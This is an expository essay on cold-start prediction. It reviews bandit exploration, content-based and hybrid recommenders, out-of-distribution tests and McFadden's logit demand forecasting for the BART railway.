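where $\alpha$ is the predicted rate, $n$ is how many times the item has appeared on someone's screen, and $e$ is how many of those people engaged with it. $N$ is the number of showings that the prediction is worth. Say that $\alpha$ is 5% and $N$ is 100. If one person in the first 100 engages, the estimate drops to 6/200, or 3%. After 900 showings with nine engagements it is 1.4%, and the prediction hardly matters any more.

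In these terms, Pilászy and Tikk found that film metadata had an $N$ of less than ten. The figure could be much larger at Pinterest, because scrolling past a picture reveals far less than giving a film two stars. The company's experiments also suggest that descriptions are still very useful there. On one of its main surfaces, changes to the features in the ranking model, such as better embeddings of the content, increased engagement with little-seen items by about 19%. Setting up a dedicated pool of promising new items increased it by about 17%. Both figures are sums of results from separate launches since 2024, so the comparison is rough.

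### Getting the first reactions

A system that only shows people what it expects them to like may never show them a cold item, so the item stays cold. Gudmundsson and colleagues also found that ranking models rely heavily on an item's past engagement because it predicts so well. As a result, the models tend to overestimate old items and underestimate new ones, in effect treating a missing record as a bad one. One remedy that worked was to blank out items' engagement records at random during training, which forced the models to rely more on content.

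The other remedy is exploration, which means showing people some items to find out how they react. The simplest way is to reserve a few slots for new items. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, tried this on one of the largest short-video services. An ordinary experiment, which divides only the users, would not have worked, because a new video that took off with one half of the users would also be shown to the other half. So they divided the videos too, and each group of users saw only its own group of videos. After a set number of positive reactions, a video could no longer use the reserved slots and had to compete for the ordinary ones. The researchers counted only the reactions it received after that.

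With reserved slots, 119% more videos went on to get over 100 further positive reactions within a week, and 59% more got over 1,000. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed 10,000 reactions, and the increase was similar for one million and ten million. So the original system had apparently been overlooking videos that would have pleased very large audiences. But part of the short-term gain arose because creators whose videos got a chance went on to make more successful ones, which kept widening the gap between the groups.

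Reserved slots leave open how often to show each new item. Algorithms for this are called bandits, after the gambler who must decide which slot machines to keep playing while still finding out how well each one pays. One of the most popular is Thompson sampling. It keeps two numbers for each item, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, which go up by one with each success and each failure. Every time it has to choose, it draws a random success rate for each item,

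$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)$$

and shows the item with the highest draw. The Beta distribution is wide when there is little data and narrows as the data grow, so an item with a short record sometimes gets a high draw and another chance.

Suppose 40 of the last 1,000 people shown a game's thumbnail clicked on it. The system represents its click rate as Beta(41, 961), which has an average of about 0.04. The developer then adds a new thumbnail, which starts at the usual default of Beta(1, 1), where every click rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The system draws a rate at random from each distribution, gets 0.043 for the old thumbnail and 0.37 for the new one, and so shows the new one. The user ignores it. The new thumbnail moves to Beta(1, 2), and its average falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which is still far too optimistic. Users would have to ignore it 16 times in a row, including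 this first time, before its chance of drawing a rate above 0.04 fell to about one half.

Sixteen wasted showings would be tolerable, but large systems often update their numbers only every few hours. Until then, the new thumbnail wins about 96% of the draws, however bad it is. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, tested a fix at the gaming platform Roblox. They set the new thumbnail's starting numbers so that it would beat the current best one with a chosen probability, such as 10%. In a 20-day trial, the share of showings given to thumbnails that eventually lost fell from 64.1% to 50.6%, and the share that led to a reasonably long play session rose by 0.19%.

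The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. Whenever a new thumbnail arrived, the old procedure also threw away the records of all the existing ones, so some of the gain must come simply from keeping those records. In the trial, new thumbnails ended up winning about 72% of the time, whether they started with a 3% or a 10% chance of beating the best one. The starting numbers were therefore much too low as forecasts of how good new thumbnails are, but they still worked because their purpose was to limit the damage while the data came in.

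Pinterest has explored on a larger scale. Its simplest bandit rule gives each item a bonus that shrinks as more people see it. This rule and other changes have contributed to a 350% increase since 2024 in how often people are shown new content. To find out whether people benefit, Pinterest limits one group of users to content from before the experiment started. It gives another group new content too, but removes an equal amount at random so that both groups have the same amount to choose from. The benefit, measured as the extra successful visits that came from having new content, was 24% higher in North America in 2025 than a year earlier and 49% higher elsewhere, though the total number of successful visits grew by much less. The bandit rules contributed only modestly in the part of Pinterest that has separate results for each change. The simple bonus increased engagement with little-seen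 items by 3%, and a more elaborate version increased it by another 5%.

The companies' figures measure engagement, not how accurately a system predicts what people will think of a new item. A system can increase engagement by showing people more new items, even if its first guess about each one is poor.

### Choosing whom to ask

Suppose only Ana has rated the new film. The formula then gives 0.375 for all three of the film's numbers, because her five stars could mean that the film is good, that it has a lot of the first factor, or that it has a lot of the second. The prediction for Cara is 3.5 stars, her usual rating, but she will give it two. Another rating from someone just like Ana would barely help, so we need ratings from people whose tastes differ from hers.

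Anava and colleagues worked out how to choose such people before anyone has rated anything. Scale the factors so that across the whole population they average zero, have a variance of one and are uncorrelated. Without the penalty, the expected squared error for everyone else is then

$$\sigma^2 \left(1 + \operatorname{tr}\left[\left(\sum_v x_v x_v^{\top}\right)^{-1}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the part of people's ratings that the model can't explain, and the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The ratings themselves don't appear in this expression, only the vectors of the people we ask. For Ana, Ben and Cara the trace is 1.25. If Cara were at (0.5, 0) instead of (−1, 0), it would be 11, because all three raters would then be on the same side of the first factor, and the system could hardly distinguish that factor from general appeal.

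Trying every possible group would take far too long, so their algorithm starts with everybody and repeatedly drops the person whose absence does the least harm. They tested it on Netflix data by training a model with 20 factors on 17,000 films and treating others as new. The best version also gave less weight to people whose past ratings the model had predicted badly. With groups of up to 100 raters, it gave lower errors than choosing people at random, choosing the most frequent raters, or taking the first people to rate the film. However, the algorithm could only pick from people who had rated the film, so nobody refused. The researchers argue that a small reward would have much the same effect.

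On most websites, people ignore most of what they see. *ExcUseMe* (Aharon, Anava and colleagues, 2015) therefore takes almost the opposite approach. Its algorithm first picks people who respond to many items, and as soon as someone responds to the new item, it looks for people like them. It also has to decide whether to pick each person as they arrive. In simulations with two sets of film ratings and one of song ratings, it had the lowest error in every scenario and did better than the method of Anava and colleagues adapted to the same conditions.

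The two results are easier to reconcile because the studies predicted different things. Anava and colleagues predicted how many stars people would give, while the later study counted any rating, even one star, as a "positive" response. Looking for people who engage makes sense when predicting who will engage with something, but predicting who will like it also requires hearing from people who won't.

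Commercial systems have good reason to look for a receptive audience, since every test showing is also part of the service. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Google tried on a short-video service. It withholds a new video from anyone whose predicted chance of being satisfied is more than two standard deviations below the video's average so far. If 30 of the first 100 viewers were satisfied, the standard deviation is about 4.5 percentage points, so the filter skips anyone whose predicted chance is below roughly 21%. Showings of new videos fell by 20%, but the number of videos that the main system could go on to recommend rose by 10%. *Next-User Retrieval* (2025) describes a model at Douyin, a Chinese short-video app, that predicts which user will respond next to a new video. It increased interactions with creators' new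 videos by 7%, but daily active users by only 0.014%.

The drawback is that the first reactions then come from the people most likely to be pleased, so their average will be too high for everyone else. A model that uses the raters' vectors can correct for some of this, but a simple count of likes can't. To learn how a whole population would value an option, it would be better to choose people as Anava and colleagues did.

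### One other person's report

Even a single report of someone else's reaction can be useful when the alternative is to imagine the event. In two experiments in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) asked undergraduates to predict how they would feel about an upcoming five-minute speed date (25 participants) or evaluation by a peer (88 participants). Some participants got information about the event itself, while others learned only how another undergraduate had reacted to it. In both experiments, those who knew only the other student's reaction made more accurate predictions.

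The participants and independent judges had both expected information about the event to be more helpful. According to Time magazine's report on the study, people preferred to rely on their own predictions even after seeing how wrong these tended to be. The report also cites earlier findings that people overestimate how unhappy they will be after becoming disabled or missing a promotion, and how happy they will be after winning a prize or taking revenge.

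Describing a new outcome to people and asking how they would value it relies on the same kind of imagining that did worse in these experiments. Asking someone who has been through it would be better, where such a person exists.

This result calls for caution, partly because the sample was very small, at twenty-five people. A short date and a peer's evaluation are minor events, and the person reporting was another undergraduate, who probably had much in common with the participant. If two people's reactions to a range of events have the same average and spread, using one person's reaction to predict the other's beats guessing the average only when the correlation between their reactions is above 0.5. That may well hold for students on speed dates, but is much less likely for, say, a devout person and an atheist reacting to a change in the law on blasphemy. The experiments also measured how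 people felt, and people can enjoy things they think are wrong.

### When other people's reactions are enough

These methods all require somebody to have tried the option first. That is easy to arrange for films and thumbnails, and a city considering free buses could offer them in one district for a month and ask passengers what they think. But some outcomes can't be tried on a small scale or undone afterwards, so we can't collect a first rating for them.

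The second is that people's tastes in films vary along a few shared dimensions, so Ana's rating can help predict Joe's. When Koren and colleagues factorized the Netflix ratings, the most important factor had lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end, and serious films with strong female leads at the other. The next ran from quirky independent films to formulaic blockbusters. With 20 such factors, 21 numbers are enough to describe a film, so a few dozen well-chosen ratings can roughly predict how hundreds of thousands of people will like it.

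These also have to be dimensions that mattered for the old items. In the case of the hospital comedy, some viewers love jokes at the expense of sick people and others hate them. No earlier film contained such jokes, so the viewers' vectors don't distinguish the two groups. When the first ratings come in, two viewers with identical vectors may give the film 1 and 9 out of 10. The system will treat the difference as noise and predict something in between for everyone like them. Another thousand ratings would make the film's average very precise, but they still wouldn't reveal which group a person belongs to if that person has yet to see a film of this kind. The disagreement is still useful, because when people who have always agreed react to something new in opposite ways, their reactions probably depend on something that their past ratings never captured.

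## Predicting from an item's attributes

Before anyone has seen a film, a content-based recommender still has its description to go on.

### From a description to a prediction

Collaborative filtering fits each film's vector to the film's ratings, whereas a content-based recommender computes it from the film's attributes. If $a_i$ stands for the attributes and $f$ for the function that turns them into a vector, the predicted rating is

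$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_u + f(a_i)^{\top} p_u$$

The simplest $f$ adds up a contribution from each attribute. Suppose we estimate from ratings of old films that a war setting contributes (0.6, 0.1) and a true story contributes (0.1, 0.3). A new war film based on a true story then gets the vector (0.7, 0.4). The system used to predict that Joe, whose vector is (0.5, 1), would give every new film 3.4 stars. For this film, it now predicts 3.4 + 0.35 + 0.4 = 4.15 stars. It can make this prediction before the premiere because $f$ is estimated from films that people have already rated.

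Many recent systems predict which items a person will choose, not how many stars they will give. They use a formula known as softmax to turn the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i \mid u) = \frac{\exp\left(f(a_i)^{\top} p_u\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(f(a_j)^{\top} p_u\right)}$$

Training adjusts $f$ and the people's vectors to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Raising one item's probability lowers the others', so $f$ comes to reflect how the items a person chose differ from the ones they didn't.

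In these systems $f$ is usually a neural network. Engineers call it a content tower, because it stands beside a second network that turns a person's history into their vector. *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* describes a design of this kind used by the streaming service Tubi. The content tower's inputs include a title's genre, language, year and length, and embeddings of text such as the synopsis or script. The engineers gave the tower no information about who had watched a title, even for old titles, because with that information it could have memorized the old titles and been of little use for new ones. Once the tower has computed a new title's vector, the system finds the old titles with the most similar vectors and uses their records in place of the missing one. In online trials, this increased total viewing time and brought new titles to an audience sooner.

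### Learning from the ratings of old items

*Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (Meehan and Pauwels, 2026) reviews several hybrid designs that learn from the collaborative vectors of old items and can then score new ones.

DropoutNet is a network that takes both a film's collaborative vector and its attributes as inputs. The vector is so informative that an ordinary network would come to depend on it and ignore the attributes. DropoutNet therefore hides the vector at random during training, so that the network also has to predict well from the attributes alone. (Pinterest did something similar when it blanked out items' engagement records.)

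Heater trains a function to reproduce the collaborative vectors of old films from their attributes, by making

$$\sum_i \left\| f(a_i) - q_i \right\|^2$$

small while also predicting people's choices. Applied to a new film, the function estimates the vector that the film would have had if people had rated it. Pilászy and Tikk did much the same with a linear transformation, whereas Heater blends the outputs of several small neural networks.

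ALDI copies scores instead of vectors, using a method called distillation. A collaborative model trained on old films is the teacher, and a content-based student model learns to give each person roughly the same scores for those films. Scores are easier to match than vectors, because an estimated vector can be far from the original and still give the right scores if the errors lie in directions that nobody's taste depends on. After training, the student scores the new films and the teacher continues to score the old ones.

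Copying a collaborative model has a drawback, according to Meehan and Pauwels. Such a model favours popular items, and popularity is hard to guess from a description, so the copies behave erratically. In *Sparse Contrastive Learning for Content-Based Cold Item Recommendation* (2026), they propose a method called SEMCo that uses no collaborative vectors at all. It computes a vector $y_i$ from each item's content and scores a new item by adding up its similarities to everything in the person's history, $H_u$:

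$$\text{score}_{ui} = \sum_{j \in H_u} y_j^{\top} y_i$$

SEMCo still needs records of people's choices for training, because they show which similarities matter. Two jackets may look almost identical in photographs but appeal to different people, in which case training moves their vectors apart. The best version also replaces softmax with sparsemax, a variant that gives clearly irrelevant items a probability of exactly zero, so training concentrates on the items that are hardest to tell apart.

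Meehan and Pauwels tested SEMCo by withholding a random fifth of the items in four data sets. They measured Recall@20, the share of the items a person chose that appear in the system's top 20. SEMCo's best version beat the strongest of five other methods, which included Heater and ALDI, on all four data sets: 0.149 against 0.139 for clothing, 0.053 against 0.038 for electronics, 0.091 against 0.058 for music, and 0.146 against 0.129 for short videos. On electronics, the strongest other method never recommended 10% of the new products to anyone, while SEMCo recommended nearly all of them at least ten times. But with every method in that comparison, at least 60% of the new products never appeared in the top 20 for anyone who had chosen them.

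Adding up similarities works less well for people with varied interests. Suppose a listener's history contains 30 pop songs and two classical pieces. A new classical piece has a similarity of 0.9 to each classical piece and −0.05 to each pop song, so its score is 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3. A track with a similarity of 0.05 to everything scores 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 and ranks higher. If the system ignored all similarities below 0.1, the scores would be 1.8 and 0. Meehan and Pauwels get a similar effect from vectors that are mostly zeros, so that unrelated items usually have a similarity of zero. These vectors improved the ranking of new items by 17% to 76% over ordinary vectors that need about as much storage, on a measure that gives more credit for hits near the top of the list. The same problem can arise when predicting how someone would value a new fertility treatment, because most of their past judgments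 are irrelevant to it and many weak resemblances can outweigh a few close ones.

### A test on 742 withheld films

Rogers and colleagues, in *Keeping the Index Open*, compared several of these methods on the same films. They took about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of the MovieLens site and removed every rating of 742 randomly chosen films from the training data. Each method then ranked all 742 films for each person. The researchers used half of the withheld films to choose settings and the other half for the final test.

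A random ranking puts each film in the top 20 with a probability of 20/742, which gives an expected Recall@20 of 0.027. Matrix factorization scored 0.031. A method with no training scored 0.058 by comparing the text embedding of each withheld film with that of the last film in the person's training record. DropoutNet, Heater and ALDI, the three methods designed for cold items, scored between 0.094 and 0.124. A content tower scored 0.172. For someone who had rated 16 of the test films, a recall of 0.172 means that about three of them appear in the top 20, compared with fewer than one by chance.

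| Method | Recall@20, withheld films | Recall@20, films in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.027 | about 0.007 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.031 | 0.276 |
| Text similarity, no training | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| DropoutNet | 0.094 | 0.241 |
| Heater | 0.106 | 0.256 |
| ALDI | 0.124 | 0.267 |
| Content tower | 0.172 | 0.113 |
| Content tower plus matrix factorization | 0.172 | 0.276 |
| The same, with another text encoder | 0.195 | 0.276 |

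The two columns are not directly comparable, because there were 2,964 old films to rank and only 742 new ones. The content tower scored 0.172 on new films, about 6 times chance, and 0.113 on old films, about 16 times chance. So it did not predict new films better than old ones, despite the higher score. Matrix factorization scored about 40 times chance on old films.

A hit in this test means that the person rated the film, even if they gave it one star. The scores therefore measure how well each method predicts what people will choose to watch. That is related to what they will value, but people sometimes dislike films they chose.

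The text embeddings came from a language model that processed the films' titles. All the films were more than twenty years old, so the model had probably been trained on plenty of writing about them, even if they were new to the recommender.

A good encoder was not enough by itself. When Rogers and colleagues gave the same embeddings to Heater and DropoutNet, Heater's score fell from 0.087 to 0.054 and DropoutNet's from 0.077 to 0.059, about the level of the untrained comparison. Both models used standard settings designed for much shorter descriptions, so more tuning might have helped. Replacing the tower's encoder with a newer one that does better on general text benchmarks lowered the tower's score by 19%, while an encoder trained to follow instructions raised it to 0.195.

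*DiffCold* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on these numbers, as it also withheld 742 MovieLens films. Matrix factorization again did about as well as chance, at 0.029. But ALDI scored 0.196, much higher than in the other study, and DropoutNet scored only 0.045. The paper's own method reached 0.215, or 0.234 when built on a stronger collaborative model. Differences in the films' descriptions, the tuning and the choice of films could all have contributed to the disagreement between the studies. We can be fairly confident that attributes help a great deal with films of this kind, but much less confident about which method uses them best.

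### What a description leaves out

On old films, matrix factorization scored more than twice as high as the content tower, although both used the records of the same people. A content tower must give two films with the same attributes the same vector, even if one is gripping and the other is dull. Matrix factorization fits each film's vector separately, so it can reflect a preference between the two films that their attributes don't explain.

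Descriptions also contain a lot that people don't respond to. Content that is similar in meaning may not appeal to the same audience, which engineers at Tubi call a "semantic-collaborative gap". A sequel may have the same setting, cast and themes as the original and still disappoint most of the original's fans.

Training on people's choices can close part of this gap. In the MovieLens test, comparing text embeddings without training scored 0.058, while the trained tower scored 0.172 with the same embeddings. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained method used only the last film in each person's record, but most of the improvement over chance seems to have come from learning which parts of a description matter to people, and how much. The rest of the gap comes from what the description omits, which more data about old films cannot supply for a new one.

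Similarly, even a full and accurate description of an unprecedented outcome, such as a new form of government, would need to be combined with evidence about which of its features people care about. If the description left out something that would matter to people once they lived under that government, such as how humiliating it is to deal with its officials, a content-based prediction would not account for it.

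### Cold accuracy against warm accuracy

Improving predictions for new items often makes predictions for old items worse. Zhang and colleagues call this the seesaw dilemma. In their MovieLens experiments, replacing matrix factorization with a method called GoRec raised Recall@20 on new films from 0.029 to 0.192 but lowered it on old films from 0.231 to 0.099. Another method, Heater, also did better than matrix factorization on new films and worse on old ones, but the differences were smaller.

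Their explanation is that the vectors of old films reflect everything people's behaviour has revealed, while those of new films reflect only content. If each person's vector has to work with both kinds, training it to suit one can make it fit the other less well. Rogers and colleagues had the same problem. One retrained version of their content tower improved from 0.113 to 0.131 on old films but fell from 0.172 to 0.154 on new ones, and they tried five times to train a single model that did well on both, without success.

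What worked was to train two models separately and add up their scores:

$$\text{score}_{ui} = m_{ui} + w\, c_{ui}$$

Here $m_{ui}$ is the score from matrix factorization, which they set to zero for every new film, $c_{ui}$ is the content tower's score, and $w$ is a weight chosen for the best results on old films. New films therefore keep the order the content tower gave them, whatever the weight. The combination scored 0.172 on new films and 0.276 on old ones, matching the better of its two parts in each case, with no further training. The trade-off between new and old films is therefore avoidable, and arises when the same set of numbers is used to score both.

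However, those two scores come from ranking the new films among themselves and the old films among themselves. When every method had to rank all 3,706 films in one list, the combination scored 0.125, the same as matrix factorization alone, and the content tower scored 0.067. Knowing which new films a person would prefer to other new films doesn't tell us how any of them compare with the old ones. The weight can't have helped much with this, because the researchers chose it using only old films. This matters for values because a decision about an unprecedented outcome usually involves comparing it with something familiar, such as leaving things as they are.

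DiffCold did better at ranking new and old films together. To estimate a new film's vector, it finds the ten old films with the most similar content, averages their vectors, adds random noise, and then removes the noise in 20 steps guided by the new film's content. On a single list of all the films, it scored 0.146, compared with 0.104 for matrix factorization. Starting from the ten similar films instead of pure noise raised the score on new films from 0.185 to 0.215. DiffCold also improved on its own matrix factorization for old films, from 0.231 to 0.259. But the more carefully tuned matrix factorization in the Amazon study scored 0.276 on a split of the same size, so tuning alone might produce some of that gain.

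How much a content-based model loses on old items also depends on the task. The tests so far hid a random selection of each person's ratings. Rogers and colleagues also tried predicting the next film each person would rate. A version of their model that used the order in which people rated films scored 0.350, while matrix factorization, which ignores it, scored 0.125.

### New to the system but not new in kind

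The 742 films were a random fifth of the catalogue, so for every war film among them, the training data had about four others with similar settings, casts and release dates. The system had no ratings it could use for the 742 films, but almost all their attributes were familiar, so nearly all of them belong in the first row of the table, a new item with familiar attributes. The score of 0.172 shows that a content tower can interpolate among such films, but not how it would do with a film that has smells or one that software makes afresh for each viewer.

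New items in working systems often resemble old ones too. *Leveraging Artist Catalogs for Cold-Start Music Recommendation* (2026) reports that 85–93% of interactions with new tracks involved artists who already had music in the system. Adding the average vector of the artist's earlier tracks significantly improved predictions. A random test may therefore be a fair guide to how well a music service will handle new releases, but it would be a poor guide to how people will react to a kind of music that doesn't exist yet.

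To learn about harder cases, researchers have to withhold items that differ from the training data. They can train on an earlier period and test on a later one. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that splitting the data by time is closer to how people use a recommender in practice, and that it can make both cold start and shifts in the data more severe. Researchers can also withhold a whole category.

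### When the new items differ from the old

Items are out-of-distribution when they come from a different range or mix of cases than the training data. Lin, Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Temporally and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Cold-Start Recommendation* (2023). They sorted people's interactions with clothing and short videos by date, trained recommender models on the first 80%, and tested them on the last 10%. They then divided users into three groups by how much the average attributes of each user's items differed between earlier and later interactions.

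| Recall@20 | Smallest change | Middle group | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, standard training | 0.0218 | 0.0075 | 0.0024 |
| Clothing, robust training | 0.0254 | 0.0110 | 0.0027 |
| Short videos, standard training | 0.1131 | 0.0503 | 0.0116 |
| Short videos, robust training | 0.1321 | 0.0598 | 0.0139 |

In both data sets, recall with standard training was about 90% lower in the group with the largest change than in the group with the smallest. The researchers' own robust training method sorts old items into groups by their attributes, and gives extra weight to groups that the model predicts badly and to those that seem to be growing in popularity. For example, a pandemic might greatly increase the number of videos about hygiene products. The method improved recall at every level of change, but where the change was largest it recovered only a small part of the lost recall.

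Some of the 90% decline may have other causes. The groups contained different people, and an average over a few purchases varies more than an average over hundreds. People with short histories, who are hard to predict anyway, would therefore tend to end up in the group with the largest change. The test also included both old and new items. Still, a decline this steep suggests that a good average score can hide very poor predictions for the people whose choices are changing most.

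*Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?* (Peng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that the recommender system TIGER almost completely failed to predict people's choices of new items. TIGER represents each item by a short sequence of codes derived from its content, and recommends items by generating such sequences one code at a time. The researchers trained it on earlier periods of seven data sets and tested it on later periods, in which 25% to 95% of the items people chose were new. On data from the cosmetics retailer Sephora, Recall@20 was 0.337 for old items and zero for new ones. On a data set of short social media posts, it was 0.402 for old items and 0.0009 for new ones.

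In a data set of sports products, the system's recall was zero for new items with any code that was absent from the training data. Recall was 0.00006 for new items whose codes had all occurred before, and it reached 0.01 only when the first three codes had already occurred together in the same order. Each code describes what the earlier ones left out, so the same code can mean different things depending on which codes precede it. Seeing every code in training was therefore not enough, much as seeing hospitals and comedies separately is not enough if the two interact.

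Part of the drop came from TIGER having to generate the exact sequence of codes. When Peng and colleagues kept the part of TIGER that represents the user but had it score a list of candidates instead, the share of cases with at least one correct new sports product in the top 20 rose from 0.02% to 1.4%. That rate is still low, but the increase means we can't attribute the whole drop to the items' novelty.

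Predictions can fail on new kinds of items even if people's preferences stay the same. *Using Interventions to Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Text-Matching Recommendation Systems* (2022) considers changes such as a shop adding a new category of products. It assumes that what makes a product relevant to a search never changes, and finds that text-matching models can still learn patterns that do not carry over. For instance, if every good match in the old categories happened to share a brand name with the search, a model could learn to match brand names and then do badly in a category where brands don't matter.

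Causal methods try to separate lasting patterns from temporary ones. Suppose that people who buy scented candles in December also buy red jumpers. Christmas explains both purchases, so the pattern won't help predict purchases in June. *Graph Representation Learning via Causal Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2024) argues that such background conditions cause one family of recommenders to fail when the data shift. Its method simulates variations in these conditions, infers which conditions produced the data, and trains the recommender to rely on patterns that hold across them. In tests with three kinds of shift across four data sets, it beat the other methods by up to 36.73%. That figure compares methods on shifted data, so predictions may still have been much worse than under familiar conditions.

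Another approach is to train on more varied data. *ATLAS* (2026) trained a recommender on five domains and tested it on ten others without further training. The training transferred to most of the ten, but the recommender's advantage over other methods varied by domain. Before relying on such a system in a new domain, we would want to know which of the ten tested domains the new one most resembles.

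## Forecasting demand for an option that does not yet exist

Economists were predicting reactions to cold items long before recommender systems existed. A city planning a railway has to estimate how many people will use it years before it opens. The usual method works from an option's attributes, as a content-based recommender does, but it predicts what share of a population will choose the option instead of ranking options for one person.

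### Goods as bundles of characteristics

In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed that people value goods for their characteristics. Older theory treated preferences as being about the goods themselves, so knowing people's preferences among existing goods didn't help predict demand for a new one. With Lancaster's approach, if commuters care about speed and price, we can learn how much they care about each from their choices between cars and buses, then use that to predict demand for a train that hasn't been built.

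The economist Daniel McFadden worked out a practical way to make such forecasts. As McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls, planners around 1970 mostly used gravity models. These divide a city into zones and assume that travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. They had little to offer on what a new railway would do. McFadden modelled individual travellers instead. Each option $i$ has a utility that is a weighted sum of its attributes, plus a random term:

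$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad V_i = \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \dots + \beta_k x_{ik}$$

This is an additive model like the earlier ones. The random term $\varepsilon_i$ stands for everything the analyst hasn't measured, from a bad knee to a dislike of crowds, and each person picks the option with the highest $U_i$. If the random terms are independent of one another and follow a certain bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the share of people who choose option $i$ is

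$$P_i = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

Economists call this the logit model. It is the same formula as the softmax in recent recommenders, and the analyst fits the weights the same way, to data from a survey of people's actual choices.

Suppose a railway is about to open, and a survey of commuters who drive or take the bus gives weights of −0.03 for each minute of riding, −0.06 for each minute of walking and −0.2 for each pound spent.

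| | Riding | Walking | Cost | $V$ | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 min | 0 min | £5 | −1.90 | 65% | 48% |
| Bus | 50 min | 10 min | £2 | −2.50 | 35% | 27% |
| Train | 25 min | 20 min | £3 | −2.55 | – | 25% |

To include the train, we only have to add $e^{-2.55}$ to the sum in the denominator. The model predicts that a quarter of commuters will use it, although nobody in the survey has ever taken a train.

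### The BART forecast

McFadden tested his approach on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway then under construction in the San Francisco area. His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, and interviewed them again in 1975, when the trains were running. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden describes that forecast as a loose use of gravity models "with a dollop of BART boosterism". His team predicted 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%.

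| Journey to work | Actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% |

BART's own first forecast of its total ridership was just as far off. BART predicted 258,500 riders for 1975 but had 131,400. A comment in ACCESS Magazine (2016) gives these figures and adds that few later rail forecasts in other cities came close, even though McFadden's models were available to anyone.

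The match between 6.3% and 6.2% is less impressive than it looks. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977), by Kenneth Train, an economist who worked on the same project, gives the details of the test. Train fitted a model to 771 workers surveyed before BART opened and used it to predict the choices of about 635 workers surveyed afterwards. The model treated BART as three options, depending on whether people reached the station on foot, by bus or by car. It predicted that 12.3% of the later sample would use BART, but only 6.8% did. The largest error among the three options was for people walking to the station, whose share was predicted to be 7.5% but was actually 0.6%, or four people.

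To see how well the model handled everything else, Train then removed those four people from the sample and the option of walking to BART from the model. With these changes, the predicted BART share was 6.3% and the actual share was 6.2%. The other six figures in the table above also match Train's revised ones to the first decimal place. So the famous forecast seems to leave out walking to BART, the option the model got most wrong, and nobody could have known to leave it out before the trains ran. Only 39 people in the reduced sample used BART, which gives the actual share a standard error of about one percentage point, so agreement to a tenth of a point was partly luck. The full model's forecast of 12.3% was only slightly better than the official 15%.

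### Red buses and blue buses

One possible cause was a well-known flaw in the logit model. In the invented example, the ratio of drivers to bus passengers is 1.8 before and after the train arrives, and it would stay at 1.8 whatever other options we added. Economists call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives. It makes forecasting simple, because the model assumes that a new option takes the same proportion of customers from every old one, but the forecast is wrong when the new option closely resembles an old one.

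The most famous illustration, which TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions* also uses, involves red and blue buses. Suppose the bus company in our example paints half its red buses blue, and we enter the two colours as separate options, each with a utility of −2.5. The model now predicts a share of 48% for the car and 26% for each colour of bus, which means a quarter of drivers would switch to the bus because of the repainting. In reality, the car would keep its 65% and the two colours would share the rest.

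The error comes from assuming the random terms are independent. Someone who avoids red buses because of a bad knee will avoid blue buses for the same reason.

Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, presents the usual remedy, which is to put similar options into a group called a nest. It is as if people first chose between the car and public transport, and then chose a particular kind of public transport. The nest competes with the car as a single option with the utility

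$$V_{\text{nest}} = \lambda \ln \sum_{j \in \text{nest}} e^{V_j/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. At 1, this is the ordinary logit model. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the nest becomes worth only as much as its best member, so a second colour of bus adds nothing and the car keeps its 65%. If we put the bus and the train in a nest with $\lambda$ at 0.5, the train gets 20%, the bus 23% and the car 57%. The train now takes more passengers from the bus than from the car, whereas in the ordinary model it took nearly twice as many from the car.

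Mixed logit lets the weights differ from person to person. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive nine times out of ten and the other half drive one time out of ten, so the car's overall share is 50%. If we apply the logit formula to each half separately, it predicts that painting some of the buses will lower the car's share to 82% in the first half and 5% in the second, for an average of 44%. With one set of weights for everybody, the predicted share is 33%. The more people's tastes differ, the closer the prediction gets to the correct 50%. McFadden and Train, in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, prove that under mild conditions a mixed logit model can approximate any model in which people choose the option with the highest utility as closely as we like.

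Even with this flexibility, someone has to decide what a new option resembles, such as whether a train belongs with buses, and how similar the two are. That similarity is hard to learn from people who have only ever had one kind of public transport.

The flaw mattered only a little in the BART test. The ordinary logit model overpredicted total public transport use by 37%. Train also tried two models that group the public transport options, and they overpredicted it by 35% and 22%.

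### What the bus data could not show

Logit models usually add a constant to the utility of each mode of transport to represent the average effect of everything the analyst hasn't measured, such as comfort or safety. Nobody had used BART when the team fitted the model, so they couldn't estimate a constant for it. They used the bus constants instead, applying the one for walking to a bus to walking to BART, and the one for driving to a bus to driving to BART. In effect, they forecast demand for a bus with BART's travel times and fares.

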